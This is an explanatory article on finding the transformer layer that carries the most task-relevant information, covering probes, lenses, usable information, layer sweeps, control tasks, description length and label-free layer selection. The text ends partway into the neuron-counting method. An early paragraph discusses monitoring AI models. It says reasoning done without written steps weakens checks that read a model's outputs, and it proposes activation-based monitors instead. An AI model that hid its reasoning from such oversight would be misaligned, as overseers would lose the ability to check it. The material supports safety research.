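# How to find the layer of a transformer that carries the most task-relevant information

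## What a layer is and what it means for it to carry information

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and then outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Each layer consists of an attention part, which moves information between tokens, followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. GPT-3 has 96 layers. Anyone with access to a model's weights can record the vectors after any layer, which are called activations.

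Much interpretability research, the study of what happens inside such models, starts from these recordings, so it requires choosing a layer. Someone who builds a detector for harmful text trains a classifier on the activations of some layer. Steering, which means adding a vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour, also has to be done at some layer. Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders (explained below) on one layer at a time. Covering the whole model takes a lot of compute. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) reports that training even a single autoencoder shared by all layers takes about as much compute as training a separate one for each.

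The last layer is often a poor choice, even though it is the obvious default. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used the output of every layer of several models as input to 32 text-embedding tasks. An intermediate layer beat the last on nearly every task, with average gains of 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle of the network.

Safety work has made the choice of layer more pressing. Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), expects that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models reason more without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The proposed remedy is monitors that inspect activations directly, which have to be attached to particular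 layers.

### The residual stream

At each token position the model keeps one running vector, the residual stream. A layer does not replace this vector. It computes an update and adds it. Write $h_\ell$ for the state at layer $\ell$, meaning the vector just after block $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ for what the block computes. The rule, which Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, give with slightly different numbering, is

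$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

(The formula leaves out that $F_\ell$ also depends on the states at other positions, through attention.) Applying the rule repeatedly shows that the state at layer 20 is the original token vector plus twenty updates. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it. The paper reports hints that some neurons and attention heads remove information by adding its negative.

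Information present at layer 20 may come from a much earlier layer, such as layer 5. Adjacent layers also tend to have similar states. Lawson and colleagues found that this similarity increases with model size, so in a large model a difference of one or two layers may mean very little.

### Neurons, features and two ways of reading a state

A neuron is one coordinate of an activation vector, but papers differ on which vector they mean. Some use the residual stream, which Elhage and colleagues point out has no privileged basis, because one could rotate it, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour but different coordinates. Others use the hidden layer of the feed-forward network, which does have a privileged basis because a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. Each feed-forward neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector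 to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). A layer typically has four times as many of these neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. A ranking of residual-stream coordinates and a ranking of feed-forward neurons therefore rank different things, even when both papers use the word "neuron".

Researchers moved away from neurons largely because a single neuron often activates on several unrelated inputs. The sparse autoencoder is the usual substitute. It is a small network trained to rewrite an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. An encoder turns $x$ into a long vector $z$ in which all but $k$ entries are zero, and a decoder then rebuilds the original as

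$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b.$$

Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of $z$ is how strongly that feature is present. By default, Lawson and colleagues use a dictionary with 64 times as many entries as the state has dimensions, and they set $k$ to 32. Pythia-70m, the smallest model they studied, therefore has 32,768 features, of which at most 32 are active at a given token and layer.

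It is again an open question whether interpretability work needs features or can use neurons directly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to the output rather than what activates them, and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, with the working hypothesis that most neurons in models of every size are understandable as they are. Researchers use both neurons and features, and most of what can be said about counting them applies to either.

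Researchers commonly find out what a state contains by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the activations, such as its sentiment or a word's part of speech. The model stays frozen while the probe is trained. Most probes are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum of the coordinates and turn it into a probability.

The logit lens needs no training at all. It takes the model's own output head, which normally converts the last state into next-token scores, and applies it to an earlier state:

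$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\, W_U,$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that maps vectors to scores over the vocabulary. This amounts to deleting every update after layer $\ell$ and looking at what the model would then predict. On GPT-2 it worked reasonably well. On other models of the period Belrose and colleagues found it unreliable. With BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top-ranked token in more than half the layers was often just the input token. Their remedy, the tuned lens, trains a correction for each layer that translates its state into the coordinates which the output head expects, and it gave markedly better predictions on the models they tested. Anthropic's more recent Jacobian lens, described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, derives such a translation from the average effect that a small change at one layer has on the final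 states, over a thousand prompts. Even so, its readouts are noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model.

Those early layers contained information that the logit lens failed to decode, since the tuned lens recovered sensible predictions from the same states. This raises the question of what it means for a layer to contain information.

### Why "most information" is ambiguous

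The standard measure of the information a state $X$ carries about a property $Y$ is Shannon's mutual information, $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$. This is the uncertainty about $Y$, in bits, minus the uncertainty that remains for an observer who has seen $X$. The definition assumes that the observer has unlimited computing power.

A basic theorem, the data processing inequality, holds that computing on data cannot increase its mutual information with anything else. Now let $S_\ell$ stand for the states at all token positions after layer $\ell$, with $S_0$ for the token vectors at the start. The model computes $S_1$ from $S_0$ alone, $S_2$ from $S_1$ alone, and so on, and therefore

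$$I(S_0;Y) \geq I(S_1;Y) \geq \dots \geq I(S_L;Y).$$

On this measure, no layer can carry more information about a task than the input does. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, assume that no two sentences ever produce the same vectors. This is a mild assumption, since there are only countably many sentences and a continuum of possible vectors. Under it, one can in principle recover the sentence from the model's states, so the states contain exactly as much information about syntax, or anything else, as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues proved this for BERT, an early language model, but the argument does not depend on BERT. If the assumption holds at every layer, Shannon information is the same at every depth.

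At a single position, however, Shannon information can grow with depth. In the text "The capital of France is", the vector at "is" before the first layer reflects only that token and perhaps its place in the sequence. Attention then copies information from other positions, and a few layers later the vector at "is" may well carry both the country and its capital. The inequality permits this because the later vector at "is" doesn't depend only on the earlier vector at "is".

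This does not give a useful way to rank layers. The assumption that no two vectors coincide also covers single tokens, so, as Pimentel and colleagues note, some function maps the vector of one token back to its whole sentence. Once attention has mixed in a little of every earlier token, the state at "is" determines the entire text up to that point, ignoring the limited precision of computer arithmetic. The Shannon curve for a single position therefore also rises steeply at first and then flattens.

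Pimentel and colleagues concluded that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the representations. Their experiments show that real probes are far from perfect. They trained deep networks to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, either from multilingual BERT or from fastText, which assigns each word a fixed vector regardless of context. In theory BERT cannot do worse than fastText, but it did better in only five of the eleven languages. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT, compared with 0.23 with fastText. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning the right function from a finite training set, and urged the field to define "ease of extraction" properly.

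### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply such a definition. They replace Shannon's unlimited observer with a restricted set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, for example all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty is now the lowest average loss that any member of the set can achieve:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right],$$

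where $f[x](y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ gives to the true answer $y$ after seeing $x$. Write $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ for the same quantity when the predictors see nothing. The usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, this measure is the same as Shannon's. If $\mathcal{V}$ is smaller, the data processing inequality no longer applies, and computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message whose key is in principle computable. It has the same Shannon information as the plain text, but any realistic reader can use almost none of that information until someone decrypts the message. Similarly, *Data Checklist* (2024) describes learned features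 in general as making existing information more usable without creating any.

For example, suppose the input is one of four equally likely phrases: "good", "not good", "bad" or "not bad". Let $a$ be 1 if the adjective is positive, and $b$ be 1 if "not" is present. The whole phrase is positive when exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is 1, so its label $y$ is their exclusive or (XOR). If the state at layer 3 stores $a$ and $b$ along two separate directions, it carries one full bit of Shannon information about $y$, because $a$ and $b$ together determine $y$.

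A linear probe computes a score $w_1 a + w_2 b + c$ and converts it into a probability. Its scores for the two positive phrases, "good" and "not bad", add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2c$, and so do its scores for the two negative phrases, "not good" and "bad". Changing the weights to raise one total raises the other by the same amount. The probe therefore gets its lowest loss by answering 50% every time, which means the usable information for linear probes is zero.

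Now let layer 4 contain a feed-forward neuron that computes $n = \max(0,\, a + b - 1)$. It is active only for "not good". If it writes its activation along a third direction, then $a + b - 2n$ equals the label in all four cases, and a linear probe on layer 4 can read off the full bit. The Shannon information has not moved. If layer 9 later clears that third direction to make room for something else, the usable information falls back to zero, although $a$ and $b$ are still in place. (The choice of score matters as well. Judged by accuracy instead of by loss, a linear rule could get three of the four phrases right at layer 3, and the contrast between the layers would look milder.)

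*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case of this example, in which a highly nonlinear encoding may have high total information but low usable information. Researchers who report that one layer carries more information about a task than another nearly always mean usable information, whether they say so or not. Usable information can also be estimated from data with known error bounds, whereas Shannon information is hard to estimate for high-dimensional vectors.

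The drawback is that one cannot say which layer carries the most information without specifying the property, the token position and the set of permitted readers. Changing any of these can change which layer comes out best. In particular, enlarging $\mathcal{V}$ from linear probes to deep networks tends to shrink the differences between layers, since they vanish in the limit. The chosen readers also may not resemble the reader that matters most for the model's behaviour, which is the rest of the model. In the example, the feed-forward network of layer 4 uses a state from which a linear probe gets nothing. A probe can also pick up information that no later layer uses.

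Researchers have given four answers to the question of which layer carries the most task-relevant information. The first is the layer from which a classifier predicts the property most accurately, a criterion that comes close to estimating usable information directly. The second is the layer with the most units near the top when all the model's neurons or features are ranked by relevance to the task. The third, a causal answer, is the layer on which the model's output depends, as shown by activation patching, in which researchers replace activations with those from a different run and check whether the output changes. The fourth is that the search for a single layer is misguided, because the information is spread over many layers or sits at different depths for different inputs.

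## The view that the best layer is the one a classifier reads best

The simplest way to choose a layer is to train the same small classifier on every layer and keep the one where it predicts best. Researchers call this a layer sweep. In terms of usable information, the probes are the permitted readers $\mathcal{V}$, and the sweep estimates how much they can extract from each state $h_\ell$. (The match is loose, since most papers report accuracy and the definition uses log loss.)

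### How a layer sweep works

The researcher starts with labelled texts, say 10,000 sentences marked as harmful or harmless, runs each through the frozen model once, and saves the state after every layer. Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, has 64 layers, and its state after each layer is a vector of 5,120 numbers. Saving one vector per layer for each of the 10,000 texts takes about 6.6 gigabytes at two bytes per number, which fits on a laptop.

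Most probes take a single vector, but a text has many tokens, so the researcher has to choose a token position or a way to pool the vectors. In a model that generates text from left to right, the state at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. A probe on the first word of a film review therefore has no access, at any layer, to a verdict that comes later. The usual choices are the last token, the average over all tokens or, for a property of a particular word, the position of that word.

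This choice can affect which layer scores best. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, probed ten models for 58 properties of English words, such as frequency, concreteness and emotional tone. They obtained each word's vector in three ways: from the word alone, from the word inside a fixed question about its meaning, and from an average over 50 natural sentences containing it. Context improved the scores for all 58 properties. When plotted by layer, the scores for isolated words had sharper and later peaks, while those for words in context formed flat curves that stayed at 80–90% of the maximum through much of the network. Testing only isolated words would have exaggerated how much the information is concentrated at one depth.

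The third step is to train one probe per layer, with the same settings throughout. For a property with several classes, the linear probe at layer $\ell$ is

$$p(y \mid h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell),$$

where training adjusts only $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$. For a numerical property, such as a rating of concreteness, ridge regression does the same job. It is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, meaning that it has no false minima in which training could get stuck, so a dip in the curve at layer 12 is unlikely to be an accident of optimisation.

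Finally, the researcher scores every probe on texts not used in training, plots the scores against depth, and picks the layer with the highest score. When several layers are nearly tied, the top score can be due to noise.

The method dates from Alain and Bengio (2016), *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, which compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. They tested image classifiers, including ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into a thousand categories. Its probe error fell from 99% at the input to 94% after the first block and 31% after the last, with only one tiny reversal. They noted that this seems to conflict with the data processing inequality, under which later layers cannot contain more information about the category than the input does. They concluded that such networks serve to make representations computationally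 useful, not to increase their information content.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, credit two papers on language from the same year with the same idea. Liu, Gardner and colleagues then applied it on a larger scale in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (2019), comparing the layers of several language models on sixteen tasks. One of these models, ELMo, predates the widespread use of transformers and has two recurrent layers on top of a layer of context-free word vectors. Its first recurrent layer transferred best to a wide range of tasks. With language models, then, the deepest layer could no longer be assumed to be the best, and the sweep became a way to choose a layer.

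The case for the sweep is strongest when the goal is to build a detector. A detector for harmful text is usually a probe on one layer, so the sweep trains every candidate detector and tests it on its intended task. If the probe at layer 30 catches more harmful texts than the probe at layer 40 at the same rate of false alarms, that is reason enough to use layer 30, even without a theory of what the layer represents, provided that the test texts resemble those the detector will meet. Choosing an early layer also saves computation. As Skean points out in a conference presentation, someone who needs only the output of layer 18 of a 32-layer model can leave the other 14 layers out of memory.

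The case for choosing the layer a classifier reads best is weaker when the researcher wants to draw a conclusion about the model. A probe could reach high accuracy at a layer by learning the task itself, and the layer may contain information that the probe can read but the model never uses. Researchers have developed controls for the first problem.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Suppose a probe has to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech. Many English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can recognise individual words could do well by memorising each word's usual label. Its accuracy would then mostly measure how easily it can identify each word.

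Hewitt and Liang's remedy is a control task on which memorising is the only thing that works. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45, drawn with the same frequencies as the real tags. If "run" receives the tag for adjectives, it keeps that tag in every sentence. They then trained the same kind of probe on these random tags and defined

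$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe reached 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% on real tags and 92.8% on random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Its high score on real tags is poor evidence about ELMo, because the probe could have learned nearly any labelling of the vocabulary. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

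The same control reversed the ranking of the layers. With the linear probe, ELMo's second layer had slightly lower accuracy than the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe on the first layer relies on word identity, which is easier to read from that layer because it is closer to the word vectors.

However, the reversal comes entirely from the control task. From the first layer to the second, accuracy drops by 0.6 points on real tags and by 6 points on random tags. The second layer has higher selectivity only because the probe is worse at memorising random tags from it. That matters if the claim is that a layer represents grammatical categories over and above words. It matters much less to someone who wants a tagger, at least if the tagger will meet the same vocabulary in use as in training. The reversal also doesn't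 hold for every task. When the task was to link each word to the word it depends on grammatically, a simple bilinear probe did better on the first layer on both measures, with an accuracy of 89.7% against 84.5% and a selectivity of 6.7 against 6.2.

An older control replaces the trained model with an untrained one, to correct for the often large share of a probe's accuracy that a random network of the same shape can provide. Alain and Bengio found that the layers of an untrained digit classifier cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe on an untrained recurrent layer above ELMo's word vectors tagged 96.3% of words correctly, almost as many as on ELMo's trained second layer. Accuracy alone would suggest that training added almost nothing to that layer, but selectivity was much lower for the untrained layer (20.6) than for the trained one (31.4).

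### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, object that selectivity still depends on probe settings that researchers must tune by hand. They replace accuracy with a measure that also includes the effort needed to achieve it.

Suppose Alice has a set of activation vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and their labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, while Bob has only the vectors. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe, she can send a label to which the probe gives probability $p$ in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so labels it predicts confidently and correctly take almost no bits. But Bob doesn't have the probe at first, and conveying it to him also takes bits. The total number of bits is the description length of the labels given the layer, and the layer is considered better when this total is smaller.

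One version, the online code, avoids sending the probe at all. Alice sends a first block of $t_1$ labels without any help, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ classes. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right).$$

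Here $\theta_i$ stands for the weights of the probe after training on the first $t_i$ examples, and $S$ is the number of blocks.

If 1,000 labels with two classes are sent in two blocks, the first 100 labels take 100 bits at any layer. At layer A, a probe trained on those 100 examples predicts well and needs 0.2 bits for each of the remaining 900, or 180 bits, making 280 in total. At layer B, the probe has learned little from 100 examples and needs 0.7 bits per label, so the total is 730. The two layers might well reach the same accuracy after training on all 1,000 examples, in which case an ordinary sweep would rank them equally. The online code is still shorter at layer A because the property is easier to learn there.

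The other version, the variational code, charges for the probe explicitly. It adds the number of bits needed to describe the weights, to limited precision, to the number needed for the labels given those weights:

$$L_{\text{var}} = \text{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

Alice and Bob agree in advance on the distribution $\alpha$ over the probe's possible weights, and $\beta$ is the distribution after training. The first term measures how far $\beta$ has moved from $\alpha$, and it is large when the probe needs many finely tuned weights.

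Both codes measure the "ease of extraction" that Pimentel and colleagues wanted the field to define. Both also expose memorising without a separate control task. On ELMo's layer of context-free word vectors, a large probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the online code needed 302 kilobits to send the random tags and only 173 to send the real ones.

Applied to ELMo's two recurrent layers, description length gives the opposite answer to selectivity:

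| Measure, for part-of-speech tagging | First layer | Second layer | Better layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, linear probe (Hewitt and Liang) | 97.2% | 96.6% | First |
| Selectivity, linear probe (Hewitt and Liang) | 26.0 | 31.4 | Second |
| Online code, large probe (Voita and Titov) | 96 kilobits | 115 kilobits | First |
| Variational code, large probe (Voita and Titov) | 85 kilobits | 103 kilobits | First |

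Description length is also steadier than accuracy here. When Voita and Titov changed only the probe's random seed, the more accurate layer changed too. With one seed, the first layer reached 97.48% and the second 97.31%. With another, the first reached 97.38% and the second 97.48%. The description lengths kept the same order over all five seeds, with a clear gap. On other tasks the gap can be much smaller, and two estimates of description length can rank the layers differently. For classifying named entities, the first layer has the shorter variational code (27 kilobits against 30), but the second has the shorter online code (26 against 27).

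These measures disagree because they correct for different things. Held-out accuracy is the relevant measure for a detector with plenty of labelled data. Description length is more useful when labels are scarce, because it favours layers from which a probe can learn with few examples. Selectivity is mainly useful for claims about what a layer represents.

### Does the best layer move in newer models?

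ELMo has only two layers to choose between and is not a transformer, so Tikhomirova and Wulff give a better idea of how much a control matters in current practice. They study five encoders, such as BERT Large, which read a whole text at once, and five decoders with 14 to 32 billion parameters, which generate text from left to right.

For every combination of model, layer, word property and way of extracting the vector, they drew 4,000 words at random and fitted a ridge regression with five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the words serves once as the test set. They repeated this ten times and averaged the 50 resulting scores. The score was $R^2$, the share of the variation in human ratings that the probe predicts on unseen words. They then shuffled the ratings among the words, ran everything again, and defined selectivity as

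$$R^2_{\text{sel}} = R^2_{\text{obs}} - R^2_{\text{rand}}.$$

In the encoders, the best layer often depends on whether one scores layers by raw $R^2$ or by selectivity. The last fifth of the layers contains 29.66% of all peaks by raw $R^2$ but only 7.41% by selectivity. In the decoders, the choice of score hardly matters, since the last fifth contains 0.52% of the peaks by raw $R^2$ and 0.86% by selectivity. Selectivity never peaked in the final layer of any model.

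The shift in the encoders is harder to interpret than it looks, because the shuffled control measures something different from Hewitt and Liang's random tags. Their test sentences repeat words from the training sentences, so a probe can score well on the control by memorising. In the psycholinguistic study the test words are all new, so memorising the shuffled ratings of the training words doesn't help. The control scores accordingly ran from −0.58 to −0.01, where a negative $R^2$ means that the probe did worse than guessing the average every time. These scores measure how badly the probe overfits to noise at a given layer. Selectivity subtracts the control score, and subtracting a negative number raises the result, so it roughly cancels the effect of overfitting at each layer. That is reasonable when the question is what a layer represents. But a detector trained on the same 4,000 words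 would still overfit, so the raw score is the better guide to how it would perform.

### Summarising the whole curve

The peak is a poor summary of a flat curve. If layers 15 to 40 all score within a point of one another, naming layer 27 as the best suggests more precision than the data support. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) instead uses two averages, both based on probes that can draw on several layers at once.

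The first probe receives a weighted mixture of all the layers. For the token at position $i$ its input is

$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell)},$$

where layer 0 is the layer of word vectors, the weights $s^{(\ell)}$ are positive and add up to 1, and $\gamma$ is an overall scale. Training sets the weights together with the rest of the probe. The "centre of gravity" is the average layer under these weights:

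$$\bar{E}_s[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \, s^{(\ell)}.$$

With weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 on layers 0 to 4, for example, it is 2.6.

The centre of gravity can mislead when the weights are spread out. Equal weights on all 25 levels of BERT-large, from the word vectors to layer 24, give a centre of gravity of 12, and so does a single weight of 1 on layer 12. Tenney and colleagues therefore also report how far the weights are from uniform. For two of their eight tasks, one of them classifying the relation between two phrases, the weights were close to uniform, so the centre of gravity is little help in locating the information. The weights also depend on the scale of the vectors, so a layer whose vectors are twice as long as another's needs only half the weight to make the same contribution.

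The second summary asks how much each additional layer helps. Here the researchers train a series of probes, where the probe $P^{(\ell)}$ receives a mixture of layers 0 to $\ell$ only. The gain from layer $\ell$ is

$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \text{Score}(P^{(\ell)}) - \text{Score}(P^{(\ell-1)}),$$

and the "expected layer" is the average layer weighted by these gains:

$$\bar{E}_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \, \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}.$$

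Suppose that the probes score 0.60, 0.80, 0.88, 0.90 and 0.90 as the top layer available to them goes from 0 to 4. The gains are 0.20, 0.08, 0.02 and 0, which add up to 0.30. The expected layer is then

$$\frac{1(0.20) + 2(0.08) + 3(0.02) + 4(0)}{0.30} = \frac{0.42}{0.30} = 1.4.$$

The score first reaches its maximum at layer 3, but the expected layer is 1.4. The expected layer is roughly the depth at which an average example becomes solvable, leaving out examples that were already solvable from the word vectors and those that never become solvable. Here, most of the remaining examples become solvable at layer 1, which pulls the average down. Someone who rounded 1.4 and attached a detector to layer 1 would score about 0.80, instead of the 0.90 available at layer 3.

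The formula also needs the cumulative probes. With ordinary single-layer probes, the score can fall at deeper layers, which makes some gains negative. If the last score in the example were 0.70, the gains would be 0.20, 0.08, 0.02 and −0.20, and the expected layer would be −3.8.

In BERT-large, which has 24 layers, the two summaries gave the same order for the main linguistic tasks: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Older language-processing software ran its stages in this order, hence the paper's title. The two summaries gave different depths, though. For many tasks, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts, since shallow statistics are enough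 to guess many cases.

In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022), Niu, Lu and Penn re-examined this work on the order of tasks and found no conclusive empirical support for a neat separation of tasks by layer. Their probing method, GridLoc, accounts for token position, training round and random seed as well as layer, and it found regularities stronger than those across layers. Their criticism applies to any method that summarizes a layer sweep with a single number, because averaging over layers always produces some order, and two tasks can have different average depths even when their curves overlap almost completely.

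Some ordering by depth reappears in newer models. Tikhomirova and Wulff computed a similar centre of mass for each of their 58 properties, weighting every layer by how far its selectivity exceeded that of the model's worst layer. Word frequency tended to come early, and concreteness and emotional tone later. The ranking of the properties correlated above 0.3 between every pair of models, and above 0.7 for some pairs of the same type. A correlation of 0.3 is weak, so the order found in one model doesn't reliably predict the order in another.

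*Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, argues that feeding a probe a mixture of layers does not remove the need to choose among them. According to its abstract, task-relevant information rises and falls with depth in ways that naive aggregation cannot recover, and the proposed method selects particular layers.

### Intermediate layers on a broad benchmark

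Most probing studies test for linguistic properties. The 32 tasks used by Skean and colleagues are closer to what people use text embeddings for. They include sorting customer requests by intent, grouping scientific papers by subject from their titles, and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Some tasks train a classifier on the embeddings, while others, such as clustering, use the distances between them directly. Intermediate layers beat the last by 2% to 16% on average, and this finding is more convincing than a result from linear probes alone because it holds for several ways of using the embeddings.

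An earlier paper by the same group, *Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024), reports gains at the lower end of that range. For Pythia-410M, a small transformer, the average score was 49.8% at the last layer and 53.3% at the best layer. For an 8-billion-parameter transformer already adapted for embeddings, the figures were 64.7% and 66.8%. Picking the best of many layers on the same scores slightly inflates the best layer's result, but chance is not a plausible explanation, because another layer beat the last one on at least 96% of the tasks in every model.

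The later paper also helps explain why Alain and Bengio saw accuracy rise through to the last layer. Skean and colleagues tested five image transformers and found the same steady rise in four of them. The exception was AIM, whose accuracy peaked in the middle layers. AIM predicts an image patch by patch, as a language model predicts text token by token. They take this as evidence that the training objective, rather than the type of data, causes the middle peak. One model is weak evidence, but the result fits their view that the last layers of a language model specialise in predicting the next token.

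### Choosing a layer without labels

A sweep needs labelled examples. Skean and colleagues also tested whether three kinds of measure could identify a good layer from the shape of its activations alone.

The first is entropy. Put the vectors of the tokens in one prompt into the rows of a matrix $Z$, compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $ZZ^\top$, and divide each by their sum to get shares $p_i$. The prompt entropy, in the version they mostly use, is

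$$S_1(Z) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

If the vectors spread equally over four directions, the entropy is $\log 4$. If they all lie along one direction, it is zero, and the layer has compressed the prompt heavily.

The second is curvature, the average angle by which the path from token to token turns. With $v_k = z_{k+1} - z_k$ for the step from one token's vector to the next, a prompt of $n$ tokens has curvature

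$$\bar{C} = \frac{1}{n-2} \sum_{k=1}^{n-2} \arccos\left(\frac{v_{k+1}^\top v_k}{\|v_{k+1}\|\,\|v_k\|}\right).$$

A straight path has a curvature of zero.

The third kind measures invariance. The researchers made two damaged copies of each prompt, with split words and typos, and checked whether the two copies' vectors were closer to each other than to those of other prompts. They used three such scores, called InfoNCE, LiDAR and DiME.

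In Pythia-410M, all the measures were strongly associated with the average task score across layers, and DiME, curvature and InfoNCE did best. In BERT, the best were LiDAR and the entropy computed across prompts instead of within them. So the best measure depends on the model, and someone without labels cannot tell which one to use. The evidence is also thinner than the number of tasks suggests, because the correlation is computed across layers. Pythia-410M has only 24 layers, and neighbouring layers have similar states.

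Even the direction of the relation between these measures and performance is uncertain. The headline results use distance correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and so cannot show direction. When measured by rank correlation, nearly all the measures in Pythia-410M were inversely related to performance, including DiME, although a higher DiME score is meant to indicate a more robust representation. An inverse relation is expected for entropy if, as one theory holds, the middle layers of text-generating transformers do well because they discard irrelevant detail. *Does Representation Matter?* reports a correlation of −0.43 between entropy in the layers of Llama3-8B and performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but no such relation in Mamba2-8B, which is not a transformer.

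On this basis, Skean and colleagues recommended in a 2025 conference talk that people without labels use the layer with the lowest prompt entropy, and put the improvement at 5–10%. They suggested that people who can test try the layers between 20% and 70% of the model's depth, which would be roughly layers 13 to 45 in Qwen3-32B.

*LAYERSCOPE* (2026), a later study of video and multimodal models, found no geometric measure that reliably identified the best layer. One of the measures was local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the activations vary around a given point. Its correlation with performance ranged from −0.935 to +0.962 depending on the model and the task. In a single model it was +0.942 on one video dataset and −0.656 on a clustering task from another. Over 21 comparisons, choosing the layer with the lowest dimension reduced performance by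 an average of 4.47% relative to the best layer, and choosing the one with the highest reduced it by 9.97%.

RankMe, a measure closely related to the entropy above, was more stable but also did not consistently identify the best layer. In two of the video models, performance rose with RankMe, whereas in Pythia it rose as entropy fell. A rule learned from language models would therefore have favored the layers with low RankMe in those two video models, which performed worse.

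People are building such rules into detectors anyway. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026), a paper on detecting made-up statements in a model's output, describes two label-free criteria: choose the layer with the lowest curvature, or the one with the highest intrinsic dimension. The second resembles the worse of the two dimension rules in *LAYERSCOPE*, although the models and tasks there were very different. A sweep takes little work once the labels exist, so a developer could check such a choice directly with even a few hundred labelled examples.

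## The view that the best layer holds the most top-ranked neurons or features

Unlike a layer sweep, which compares whole layers, the counting method ranks all of a model's neurons or features together by their relevance to a task, then counts how many of the top-ranked ones are in each layer. Papers tend to imply this view more than they argue for it, through statements that a model captures a property in the layers where the top neurons for that property are.

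### How the count works

The method has five steps:

1. Pool the units of all layers. BERT-base, counting its word vectors as a layer, has 13 layers of 768 neurons each, which makes 9,984.
2. Give every unit a score for its relevance to the task.
3. Keep the $k$ units with the highest scores.
4. Count how many of these come from each layer.
5. Choose the layer with the highest count.

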